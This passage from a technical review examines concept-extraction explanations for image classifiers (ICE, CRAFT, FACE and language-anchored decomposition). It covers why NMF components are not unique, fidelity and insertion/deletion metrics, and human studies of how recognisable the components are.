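so QP is another set of components and SQ⁻¹ holds its coefficients. If neither contains a negative number, this is an equally valid NMF. Some choices of Q only reorder the components or rescale them, which leaves every contribution unchanged. Other choices mix the components and can change what the explanation means.

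Suppose an image has two positions, with vectors (6, 4, 2) and (2, 4, 6), and that w = (1, 0.5, −0.5) and b = 0.1, as in the ICE example. The ear and grass components, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), rebuild both vectors exactly. The two vectors themselves also do this when used as components, as do many pairs in between.

| Components | Coefficients at first position | Coefficients at second position | Component weights | Contributions |
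|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 2.5 and −0.5 | 5 and −1 |
| (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 5) | 2.8 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 1.2 | 2.5 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| (6, 4, 2) and (2, 4, 6) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 7 and 1 | 3.5 and 0.5 |

The contributions always add up to 4, and the logit is always 4.1. The reconstruction, fidelity and model completeness errors are all zero. Yet (0, 1, 2) counts against the class, (1, 3, 5) is irrelevant to it and (2, 4, 6) counts in its favour.

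Looking at the maps would not help to choose between the explanations. All three of these components are strongest at the second position, and their maps are identical after ICE rescales each one to run from 0 to 1. A person who sees grass there would call any of them "grass". Removing the component from the reconstruction would not help either, because the logit would rise by 1, stay the same or fall by 0.5, in agreement with whichever explanation one started from.

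*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) describes the problem geometrically. The components are the edges of a cone that must contain all the data and include only non-negative vectors. If there is room between the data and the boundary of the non-negative region, the edges can move. In this example, the second edge can be pure grass, or grass mixed with up to a third as much ear. Its weight changes sign when the share of ear reaches a fifth.

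Topic-based interpretation can similarly give the same predictions with different topics. The function g could recover the same predictions from scores for either the ear and grass topics or the two vectors' own directions, because either set of scores would determine the direction of each position vector. The two extra terms in the training objective then determine the choice. The closeness term slightly favours the vectors' own directions (1 against 0.96 for ear and grass, with one nearest patch per topic), but the overlap term penalises them more (0.71 against 0.2). The result depends on λ₁ and λ₂, which the user sets.

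### When NMF has only one answer

Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, give a condition that removes this freedom. An exact NMF is unique, up to order and scale, if every component

- is the only one present at some position, and
- is the only one that uses some channel.

With two components, the condition is also necessary for uniqueness. The original toy image satisfies it because ear appears alone at the top left, grass appears alone at the top right, and each has one of the outer channels to itself, so no other pair of components fits the image. In the image with two positions, ear and grass have their own channels but appear together at both positions, so the components are not unique.

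In hyperspectral imaging, the requirement on positions is called the pure-pixel assumption. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) explains that every material needs a pixel that contains nothing else. Barez and colleagues mention only this kind of requirement when they say that NMF guarantees uniqueness, but it isn't enough for plain NMF. For example, suppose the components are (6, 4, 2) and (2, 4, 6), and each is alone at one position. Other pairs fit just as well because both components use every channel. The early uniqueness results also required certain zeros in the other factor, according to the review *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018).

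Gillis and Rajkó also state that in any unique factorization, whatever the number of components, no component can be present at every position where another one is. If every position with stripes also contains some grass, for example, one can add a little grass to the stripes component and lower the grass coefficients to compensate. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged but moves part of the weight of grass into the weight of stripes.

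This is a concern for ICE, which learns from photographs of a single class. Zebras often stand on grass, and a position vector at the last layer can depend on almost the whole photograph, so vectors that contain stripes but no trace of grass may be rare. Donoho and Stodden prove that NMF finds the correct parts for very different, artificial image collections, in which each part has its own pixels and the parts appear in all possible combinations.

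*Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) proves that the two-sided condition holds exactly when the factorized matrix contains k rows and k columns that form a block with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. In the original toy image, the top two positions and the outer two channels form such a block, with 2s on the diagonal. The image with two positions has no zeros, so it contains no such block.

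These theorems concern exact factorizations, so with ICE one would have to check the reconstruction SP instead of the activation maps. Even if SP meets a theorem's conditions, a different reconstruction might fit the activation maps equally well. Gillis and Rajkó note that most datasets fail the two-sided condition. A weaker condition, called sufficiently scattered, also guarantees uniqueness, but checking it is NP-hard in general. Gillis and Rajkó also give conditions under which some components are unique even though others are not.

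Adding a rule for choosing among the factorizations can also give a unique answer. Minimum-volume NMF picks the components that enclose the data most tightly. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that a closely related criterion gives a unique result if the coefficients are sufficiently scattered, with no condition on the components. For the image with two positions, the minimum-volume rule would select the two vectors themselves, a unique but wrong answer if the network had combined ear and grass. ICE uses plain NMF, which has no such rule.

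Assumptions about the concepts can also single out one set of components. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) proves that the original components can be recovered, up to order and scale, if they vary independently of each other. For components that are not independent, it relies instead on assumptions about how each one affects the data. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) states the general principle that the components are determined if every way of recombining them that satisfies all the assumptions is harmless, such as reordering. A small reconstruction error is not evidence that such assumptions hold.

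Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present the features of a sparse autoencoder as one valid decomposition among several, and the same advice applies to ICE. Kůr and colleagues say that their guarantees are about recovering outputs, and that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately. A guarantee about predictions covers the sum of the concepts' contributions, but not how many concepts there are, what each one contains or whether it counts for or against the class. A negative weight for "grass" is therefore weak evidence that grass lowers the score, unless there is reason to think the components are unique.

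## Experiments that rebuild, insert or remove components

Researchers can also measure directly how well components preserve a network's predictions. In the simplest experiment, they rebuild the activation maps from the components, run the rest of the network on them and compare the new prediction with the original. In later experiments, they use only some of the components to find out which ones the prediction depends on.

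### Rebuilding the activation maps

Zhang and colleagues tested ICE on two ResNet-50 networks. One had learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and misclassified 23.85% of test images. The other had learned the 200 bird species of CUB and misclassified 15.81%. For each of the 1,200 classes, they fitted components to that class's training images, with k running from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. They then measured fidelity on other images in two ways:

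classification fidelity = share of images on which the two predictions agree

relative error = Σ |original logit − rebuilt logit| / Σ |original logit|

If two images have logits of 10 and 20, and the reconstructions give 9 and 22, the relative error is 3/30, or 10%. Classification fidelity does not count errors that leave the predicted class unchanged. Relative error uses only the logit of the correct class, so it does not show when a reconstruction raises the logit of another class.

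Because every class has its own components, ICE needs a separate reconstruction for each class it scores. Zhang and colleagues kept this manageable by considering only the top five classes, presumably those with the highest original logits. If so, the network's own answer was always among the candidates, and a random guess would have matched it 20% of the time. The restriction can only raise the agreement compared with a test over all 1,000 classes.

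PCA had the best fidelity on both measures. NMF came close but fell further behind as k grew, and k-means was worst. Zhang and colleagues also used the approximate models as classifiers. With PCA or NMF and at least 30 components, accuracy was 2–5% below the original networks' accuracy. They suggest that where exact explanations matter most, the approximate model could replace the original despite this loss, because the components explain its logits with no residual.

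PCA's lead partly reflects the average vector that it adds to every reconstruction, which NMF has to do without.

### Five measures of a factorization

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* compares the same three methods on ten ImageNet classes. These are its results for the last layer of ResNet-50:

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
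| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Sparsity: share of coefficients that are zero (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between distributions (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from real activations (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

To measure instability, the researchers fitted each method to different subsets of 1,000 images, paired the most similar components and recorded how much their directions differed. The fourth measure compares the rebuilt activations as a whole with the originals, and the fifth is the distance from a rebuilt vector to the nearest original one. K-means uses one component per vector, so its sparsity of 0.95 implies that k was 20. The framework also covers sparse autoencoders, but this comparison has no scores for them.

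NMF is not the sole best method on any row. The paper recommends it as a compromise, which is reasonable if all five properties matter, but someone who wants only stable and sparse components would choose k-means. On another network, EfficientNetV2, NMF had the smallest distance between distributions (0.38, against 0.46 for k-means and 0.47 for PCA).

All five measures concern the activations, not the network's predictions. An NMF error of 0.57 means that the residual is more than half as long as the activations, yet Zhang and colleagues found that most predictions stay the same after a loss of this kind. This fits Kůr and colleagues' earlier finding that the dense layer responds only weakly to most of the residual.

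Accuracy alone may also not distinguish the methods. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) applied k-means, PCA and NMF, with 20 concepts each, to NOVUM, a classifier that represents objects as three-dimensional volumes. NOVUM's accuracy was 99.5% on its own, 99.36% with k-means, 99.39% with PCA and 99.25% with NMF. The researchers chose k-means, the worst method in Zhang and colleagues' test, because it was the sparsest and did best on their measure of faithfulness.

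### Why agreement is not enough

High fidelity shows that the components together retain the information the network needs for classification, but not that any particular component matters. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* gives the example of a St Bernard on a lawn. A grass component may be necessary to rebuild the activations, although the network might recognise the dog just as well without it.

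In a more extreme example, an explanation of "zebra" has a single component, the average position vector of all zebra photographs. Rebuilding any zebra photograph from this component would produce something like the average zebra, which the network would almost certainly classify as a zebra. If the test included only zebra photographs that the network had classified correctly, agreement would be close to 100%, even though a person would learn nothing from the component about stripes, legs or grass.

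### How insertion and deletion work

Insertion and deletion tests rank the components by importance, then add or remove them one at a time. A deletion test sets the coefficients of the most important component to zero at every position, rebuilds the activation maps and records the network's accuracy. It then removes the second most important component as well, and so on until none is left. An insertion test starts with no components and adds them in the same order.

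*FACE* turns the two accuracy curves into scores:

insertion score = (area under the accuracy curve from 0 to k components) / k

deletion score = 1/(k + 1) · Σ (accuracy with all components − accuracy after removing the top j), summed over j = 1 to k

Higher is better for both. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* instead measures the area under the deletion curve, so a lower deletion score is better there.

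In a hypothetical example, two explanations have five components each. In both, the class's logit is 10, the bias is zero, and the strongest rival class's logit stays at 3.

| Contributions | Components needed to restore the prediction | Insertion score | Removals needed to change the prediction | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.33 |

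Both lists of contributions are exactly right, but the first scores much better because all of the contribution is in one component. NMF can have several equally good solutions, so the two rows could describe the same network and image.

The example also shows that the scores cannot reach 1 when the network starts with no correct predictions. The highest possible values are then 1 − 1/(2k) for insertion and k/(k + 1) for deletion. With k = 25 components, as in most studies, these are 0.98 and 0.96.

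If every image is correctly classified at the start and its prediction changes only once during the test, the scores can be converted into numbers of components. With k = 25, the average number of components needed to restore the prediction is 0.5 + 25 × (1 − insertion score), and the average number of removals needed to change it is 26 × (1 − deletion score). A deletion score of 0.5 therefore means that the prediction changes after 13 of the 25 components are removed, on average.

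### FACE: fitting the predictions as well

FACE adds the network's predictions to the objective of NMF. With V, S and P as in ICE, it looks for non-negative S and P that

minimize ½ ‖V − SP‖² + λ · KL(original prediction ‖ rebuilt prediction)

The predictions are probabilities for all classes. The user sets λ, which weights the predictions relative to the activations. Lee and Seung's multiplicative update rules do not work with the second term, so FACE takes small gradient steps and sets any negative entries to zero after each one. Like CRAFT, FACE works on crops of the images.

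The main tests used images that the networks had classified correctly: 10,000 from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 from five classes of COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and 4,000 from four classes of CelebA (photographs of celebrities, sorted here by hair colour or the presence of a hat). With ResNet-34 and 25 components, the scores were:

| Images | Test | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
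| ImageNet | Insertion | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet | Deletion | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| COCO | Insertion | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.971 |
| COCO | Deletion | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | Insertion | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
| CelebA | Deletion | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |

FACE scored best in every comparison, with its largest lead on deletion. On ImageNet, ICE's deletion score was slightly below the 0.510 of ACE, the clustering method that ICE was meant to improve on.

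It is less clear whether matching the predictions produced FACE's lead. *FACE* reports that a small λ improves both scores, but in its ImageNet sweep, the average KL divergence was 0.302 for every λ tested from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. The penalty on the divergence therefore had no visible effect on the predictions at 10⁻⁵, the value *FACE* uses for ImageNet when it varies the number of components. At λ = 1, the divergence rose to 0.476. A larger penalty cannot increase the divergence at the true minimum of the objective, so the algorithm must have stopped somewhere else for some of these values. The penalty may well have helped on CelebA, where *FACE* uses a λ of 10⁵ and the divergence was 0.021, against 0.212 for ICE.

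The starting values of S and P made a large difference. For the ImageNet class "Golf", FACE had a deletion score of 0.92 when they came from a singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA that does not subtract the average. When they were random, the score was 0.39, lower than ICE's average on ImageNet. Random starting values also raised the KL divergence from 0.09 to 1.49 and made the components vary more between subsets of the data. Because both runs had the same objective, much of the deletion score came from how the algorithm searched for a solution.

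One possible reason is that the first direction in such a decomposition usually lies close to the average activation vector. If fitting preserves that direction, the result resembles the average-zebra explanation. Inserting the first component alone would restore the prediction, and removing it would leave only small corrections, so both scores would be nearly perfect. *FACE* reports that importance is indeed concentrated in few components. On a scale from 0 (all equally important) to 1 (one component has all the importance), its components scored 0.895 on ImageNet, compared with 0.835 for CRAFT and 0.537 for ICE. The deletion scores rank the three methods in the same order. *FACE* presents this concentration as an advantage because short explanations are easier to read, but it did not test whether people understand the components.

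### Language-Anchored Decomposition: naming first

ICE, CRAFT and FACE all leave it to a person to name the components. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, propose Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which starts from the names. It has five steps:

1. A language model suggests 25 short visual descriptions for a class, such as "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" for an electric guitar. The class name itself is forbidden.
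2. For each position in the grid, LAD draws a small red circle at that place on the photograph. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then scores how well the circled photograph fits each description.
3. These scores become the coefficients S, with one row per position and one column per description.
4. LAD keeps S fixed and learns only the components P, by minimising the same reconstruction error as ICE.
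5. For a new image, it keeps P fixed and fits the coefficients by non-negative least squares, as ICE does.

With S fixed, finding P is a convex problem, so the starting point no longer affects how small the error can get. Each component also has a name from the start. But the fifth step no longer uses CLIP, so on a new image "maple neck" marks the positions best rebuilt with that component, and the name is right only if the component captured guitar necks during training.

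Akash and colleagues tested LAD with ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes and with ResNet-50 on 364 classes of Places365, a collection of photographs of places. Agreement in this table is the share of images for which the model predicts the same class from the original and the reconstruction.

| Images | Method | Agreement | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | LAD | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
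| ImageNet | FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| Places365 | LAD | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| Places365 | FACE | 0.994 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| Places365 | CRAFT | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| Places365 | ICE | 0.995 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

Akash and colleagues define insertion and deletion only in words, but their scores never exceed the maximum possible under *FACE*'s formulas. If they used these formulas, restoring a prediction on ImageNet took about 2.8 components with ICE, 1.7 with FACE and 1.2 with LAD, and changing a prediction took about 12 removals with ICE, 1.6 with FACE and 2.5 with LAD.

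ICE's agreement of 0.997 therefore does not reflect its low deletion score. Its insertion score is fairly high, which together with the low deletion score suggests that the explanation contains several alternative sets of evidence. The top three components are usually enough for the right prediction, and the remaining 22 are usually enough without them.

Akash and colleagues tested what the names contribute by replacing the fixed coefficients with learned ones, which turns LAD into plain NMF. Agreement stayed at 1.000 and the insertion score fell only from 0.973 to 0.942, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language guides the method towards directions that are important for the classifier.

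The experiment does not quite show this, because the coefficients lost their connection to language and became free to vary at the same time. A better control would keep S fixed but make it meaningless, for example by using the similarity maps for another class's descriptions. If deletion remained high, fixing S would explain the improvement. Such a control is worth running because Kumar and Ahuja succeeded with random directions, as described earlier.

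LAD's squared reconstruction error fell by only 6%, from 1.477 with 10 descriptions per class to 1.382 with 100. This also raises doubts, because the error should have fallen much more if the 90 additional concepts had captured different things. Akash and colleagues also observe that the concepts' CLIP scores are relatively uniform before fitting. If the similarity maps for "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" are nearly the same, they provide little basis for deciding which component should get which name. Their evidence that the names fit consists of example images.

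### What a low deletion score can mean

At the last convolutional layer, a deletion test gives no information about the network beyond the components' contributions to the logits. Removing a component only subtracts its contributions, so anyone who has them for every logit can calculate the deletion score without running the test. A low score is therefore not a sign that ICE's calculation of what its components do is wrong, and it can have several other causes.

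The evidence may be spread over many components, as in the second row of the toy table. This is likely with ICE, because all its components come from images of one class. Even a minor zebra component may point more towards "zebra" than towards any other class, so the network keeps predicting "zebra" until few components remain. In that case, the deletion score of 0.545 correctly reflects the explanation's redundancy, but a user who reads only the top five components and assumes that the prediction depends on them would still be misled.

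Akash and colleagues explain one of their own low scores differently. On photographs of skin lesions, LAD's deletion score was only 0.418, though still higher than CRAFT's 0.366 and FACE's 0.254. Most of the highlighted areas lay along the edges of the lesions and on the skin around them. They argue that removing the components that highlight these areas leaves the evidence inside the lesion intact. But the test removes components from the reconstruction, which consists only of components. Since the full reconstruction always led to the original prediction, some of the components must also carry the evidence from inside the lesion. Either these components ranked too low to be removed early, or their maps do not show where their evidence comes from.

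Poor ranking can lower the score even when the components are good. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* proves that at this layer, ranking the components by their contributions to an image's logit gives the best possible insertion and deletion curves for that logit. The logit is a sum, so removing the largest terms first makes it fall fastest. The proof does not cover accuracy, which also depends on the logits of the other classes.

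Many studies rank the components differently. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) compared rankings of the same components on more than 100,000 images. Both curves were steeper with Sobol indices than with TCAV scores, so any deletion score depends partly on the ranking. Sobol indices can give a poor order because they have no sign. If three components contribute 3, −4 and 2 to the logit, the second has the highest index. Removing it first raises the logit from 1 to 5, which strengthens the prediction. *FACE* ranks the components of all three methods by Sobol indices in its example explanations. If it also did so in the deletion tests, components with large negative contributions may have lowered some scores. It also applies one ranking to a whole batch of images, although the best order can differ between images.

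Finally, the deletion score depends on the number of classes in the test. Once every component is removed, the activation maps are zero and the logits equal the biases, so the network predicts the same class for every image. Images of that class are then classified correctly again. This has little effect with 1,000 classes, but the CelebA test had only four. If the predictions for one of the four never changed, the average deletion score could not exceed about 0.72. *FACE* suggests that its score is lower on CelebA (0.635) because decisions there may rely on fewer features, but the small number of classes could account for much of the drop.

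LAD's deletion score also depends on the number of components, rising from 0.860 with 10 to 0.956 with 100. Akash and colleagues describe this as an improvement in faithfulness, but the highest possible score rises too, from 0.91 to 0.99. The result looks worse when the scores are converted into the number of removals needed to change a prediction, which is about 1.5 with 10 components and 4.4 with 100.

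The clearest case of misleading scores is a vision transformer that Akash and colleagues also tested with LAD. This network splits an image into patches but makes its prediction from a separate vector, the class token. The test removed components from the patches and left the class token unchanged. Because the class token already carried information from the intact image, the network could have made the right prediction with no components at all. Akash and colleagues rightly say that the deletion score of 0.02 cannot be compared with scores for CNNs. The same objection applies to the agreement and insertion scores, which were both 0.98.

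People with a stake in the outcome ran all of these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tested their own method, CRAFT's first author also led the work on *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, and *FACE* chose λ separately for each dataset. Bhusal, the first author of *FACE*, also co-wrote the LAD study. ICE's low deletion scores are probably not an artifact of one implementation, since plain NMF scored almost the same (0.507) in the LAD experiment. But everyone who checked those scores in these studies had a competing method, and none of the studies ranked ICE's components by their contributions to each image.

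### Adding phrases to film reviews

Insertion and deletion change activations inside the network. One can instead change the input to test whether a concept affects the prediction in practice. Yeh and colleagues did this with text, where adding a concept is easier than in a photograph.

Yeh and colleagues trained a four-layer CNN on 37,500 film reviews to classify them as negative or positive, and tested it on another 12,500. The network was right 90% of the time. Topic-based interpretation works on text as it does on images, with ten consecutive words in place of an image patch. The researchers learned four topics, which together had a completeness of 0.97. For each topic, they collected the 500 closest phrases. They then added five of these phrases, chosen at random, to the end of every test review and ran the whole network again. The unchanged reviews had an average score of 0.516, where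 0 is negative and 1 is positive.

| Topic | Frequent words in its phrases | Average score after adding phrases | Change | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.103 | −0.413 | 0.280 |
| 2 | not, too, never | 0.364 | −0.152 | 0.306 |
| 3 | love, good, character | 0.594 | +0.078 | 0.174 |
| 4 | excellent, perfect, wonderful | 0.678 | +0.162 | 0.141 |

Each topic moved the score in the direction expected from its words, but the sizes of the changes did not match the ConceptSHAP values. Topic 1 had by far the largest effect, although topic 2 has the highest ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that topic 2 helps identify mildly negative reviews that topic 1 misses. This is plausible because ConceptSHAP measures how much a topic helps recover correct classifications across all reviews, while the experiment measures how strongly the topic's phrases change the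 score.

The experiment has an advantage over deletion tests because the network processes a real, if odd, text from beginning to end. But it tests the phrases more than the topics. Adding "awful" and "waste" to a review would lower the score any competent classifier gives it, however the words were chosen. Yeh and colleagues report no comparison with phrases chosen by k-means or with random negative phrases. Without one, the result shows that the topics sort phrases by their effect on the classifier, but not that they do so better than a simple list of positive and negative words.

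## Experiments with planted concepts and with human participants

Insertion and deletion tests measure only changes in the network's own output. Researchers have tested whether components match anything a person would recognise by creating images in which they know what determines the labels, and by asking people to look at the components.

### Fifteen shapes, five of which matter

Yeh and colleagues drew images that contained up to 15 simple shapes, such as a cross. Each shape had a 50% chance of appearing in an image, independently of the others. Its colour and position were random, except that shapes never overlapped. Every image had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was yes if shape 3 was present, another if at least one of shapes 2, 3 and 4 was, and another if exactly one of shapes 4 and 5 was.

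The researchers then used each method to find five components in a network trained on these images. Ideally, each of the five relevant shapes would get its own component.

Twenty graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning judged the results. For each component, a student saw the ten closest image patches and chose the shape they had in common from the list of 15. Every student judged two methods, so each method had eight judges. The first row of the table shows how many of the five relevant shapes a student found on average. The second shows how many of a student's five answers matched the most common answer.

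| | Topic-based | PCA | k-means | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant shapes found | 5.0 | 3.875 | 3.75 | 3.0 |
| Answers that matched the most common one | 5.0 | 4.375 | 4.75 | 4.625 |
| Alignment score | 0.98 | 0.876 | 0.864 | 0.741 |

The alignment score, which needs no human judges, measures how accurately a component detects a shape. A shape counts as detected in an image if any patch's inner product with the component is above some threshold. Each shape is paired with its best component, and the score is the average accuracy over the five relevant shapes. Since every shape appears in half the images, a useless component would score about 0.5.

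The students mostly agreed on what a component showed, even when it had nothing to do with the labels. One k-means component, for example, showed a shape that no label depended on. ACE found the same shape twice, and one PCA component showed two shapes in all ten of its patches.

PCA and k-means still did much better than chance. Five shapes picked at random from the 15 would include only 1.7 relevant ones on average. Neither method uses the labels, so the network probably responds more strongly to the relevant shapes. This is mildly encouraging for ICE, which also finds its components without using the classifier, but ICE appeared a year later and was not among the methods compared.

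The perfect score of topic-based interpretation is less impressive because the method trains on the correct labels, which depend on exactly the five shapes it is supposed to find. All eight students also judged the same five components, so their unanimity does not show that a second run would do as well. Alignment stayed above 0.93 when Yeh and colleagues varied λ₁ and λ₂ between 0.05 and 0.3 and β between 0 and 0.3, which is some evidence that the result is robust.

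### What a planted answer can settle

Experiments with planted shapes can clearly show that a method has failed, because we know which concepts it should find, whereas for photographs nobody has a list of them.

But the list describes the labels, and a network may not use the listed concepts to predict them. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (2025) uses artificial time series with short planted patterns, and warns that these patterns are only a proxy for what a network has learned. The researchers train several networks on each dataset, then check whether the extracted concepts occur in the same places as the planted patterns and whether the important concepts match the important patterns.

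In the images of Yeh and colleagues, the labels largely determine what the network must detect. The shapes appear independently of each other, so a network cannot get every label right without somehow detecting all five relevant shapes. It might recognise a star by a single point, but the patches would still show a star. By contrast, a network that classifies squirrels could rely on the tail, the ears, the grass or any mixture of these.

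Isolated shapes are also an easy case for the explanation method. They never hide one another, and for any two shapes, each appears in many images without the other. In photographs, ears appear together with heads, and rabbits are often on grass. The artificial images resemble the collections for which Donoho and Stodden proved that NMF finds the correct parts, so ICE might do well on them and still fail on photographs.

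Methods can fail even on these images. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) used them to test a network that learns its own concepts while learning to classify. One of the network's concepts usually covered several shapes.

### Recognising a component

A person can recognise a component, meaning they can tell that a new image shows the same thing as the component's examples, without being able to name it or knowing how it affects the network. For example, someone might correctly match every patch of grass but not know whether grass raises the score for "squirrel". Recognising a component, naming it and predicting its effect therefore need separate tests, and recognition has been tested the most.

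Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 people online and randomly assigned them to nine groups of about 17, one for each combination of three factorization methods and three networks. In each trial, participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five components of the same class, each represented by five prototypes. They chose the component that the highlighted region belonged to, first on five practice images and then on 15 test images. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

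| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, CUB (birds) | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA on all three networks (p < 0.001), but significantly better than k-means only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF components are more interpretable than those from PCA and at least as interpretable as those from k-means. The results support the first claim well. The averages are consistent with the second, but an experiment with groups of this size could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction. The comparison also provides little direct evidence about ACE, because they used k-means on position vectors as a stand-in for it.

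The analysis excluded participants who scored below 20%. This removes careless participants but keeps lucky guessers. If everyone had guessed on the 15 test images, about 40% would have fallen below the cut-off, and the rest would have averaged 27%. The chance level for the reported scores is therefore closer to 27% than to 20%. All nine groups still scored above 27%. The rule may also have inflated PCA's scores, because confusing components produce more low scores to exclude.

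Zhang and colleagues took the test images from the 10% that activated the chosen component most strongly, to avoid asking about a tail when the photograph shows only the front half of a dog. This is sensible, but the accuracies then apply to clear examples and would probably be lower on typical photographs. The candidates were also limited to the five components with the highest weights out of ten, so the study provides no evidence about the other five.

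Fel and colleagues tested whether 36 machine learning experts and 37 laypeople could recognize CRAFT's components. Participants saw five image crops from one class and had to pick the one that came from a different component. Experts were right 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With the narrower sub-concepts that CRAFT finds at earlier layers, experts' accuracy rose to 75% and laypeople's to 67%, though only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant.

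In a second task, participants judged whether a crop fitted better with a sub-concept or with the broader concept that contained it. Both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the crop came from the sub-concept and any narrower group of similar crops would have had an advantage.

### Components against single channels

These studies do not establish whether components are easier to recognise than the single channels that Zhang and colleagues dismissed. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this with 481 participants. They took 80 channels from each of two networks and used CRAFT to find a matching NMF component for each.

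Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the channel or component and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Experiment | NMF components | Single channels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50, with matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, with matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% |

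In the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues chose weakly activating images from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones. If all the weakly activating images showed monkeys, a participant could reject a new picture of a monkey without understanding what the nine strongly activating images have in common. The researchers' own inspection of the trials suggested that this precaution worked only partly.

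Components had a significant advantage in all three experiments. They also became easier to recognise in deeper layers (correlations with depth of 0.35 and 0.38), while single channels showed no significant trend. This supports using components at the last convolutional layer. However, the study fitted each set of components to the 300 images that most activated one channel, whereas ICE fits them to the images of one class.

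The percentages themselves are harder to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-choice task for single channels but replaced the strongly activating images with images that ranked in the middle by activation. These contain almost no information about the channel, yet participants were right 60% of the time on ResNet-50. This was the original task, without matched categories, so the effect may be smaller in the later experiments. The lead of components over channels is reliable only if ruling out the wrong answer helps equally with both. ICE's task has a similar weakness, since participants could rule out some of the five candidates without understanding the right one.

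### Naming it consistently

Participants in ICE's study also described each component in one or two words. Zhang and colleagues converted the descriptions into word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. They then averaged the cosine similarity between different people's descriptions of the same component.

| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
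|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50, CUB (birds) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The methods differed significantly only on the birds, where NMF and k-means tied and both beat PCA. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, people recognised NMF components about twice as often as PCA components, but their descriptions of NMF components were only slightly more alike than their descriptions of PCA components.

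The measure may be too coarse to detect disagreement well. "Ear" and "nose" occur in similar contexts, so two people who disagree about a component can still get a fairly high similarity. Interpreting a value of 0.59 requires knowing how similar the descriptions of different components were. The share of people who choose the most common word, which Ghorbani and colleagues reported for ACE, is easier to understand.

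Participants' own impressions were an even poorer guide. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the PCA group was the most confident of the three, at 78.3%, but was right only 37.8% of the time. With Inception-V3, the NMF group was the most accurate and the least confident. Participants also rated how well they understood the explanations, how satisfied they were with them, and whether they seemed sufficient and complete. The methods differed significantly in only one of the 12 comparisons, satisfaction on the birds, where k-means had the highest rating.

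The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues found the same problem with sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. Some participants described a component in their own words and rated their confidence, and others clicked where they expected it to appear in a new photograph. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but DINOv2 also had the lowest agreement between descriptions and the least accurate clicks.

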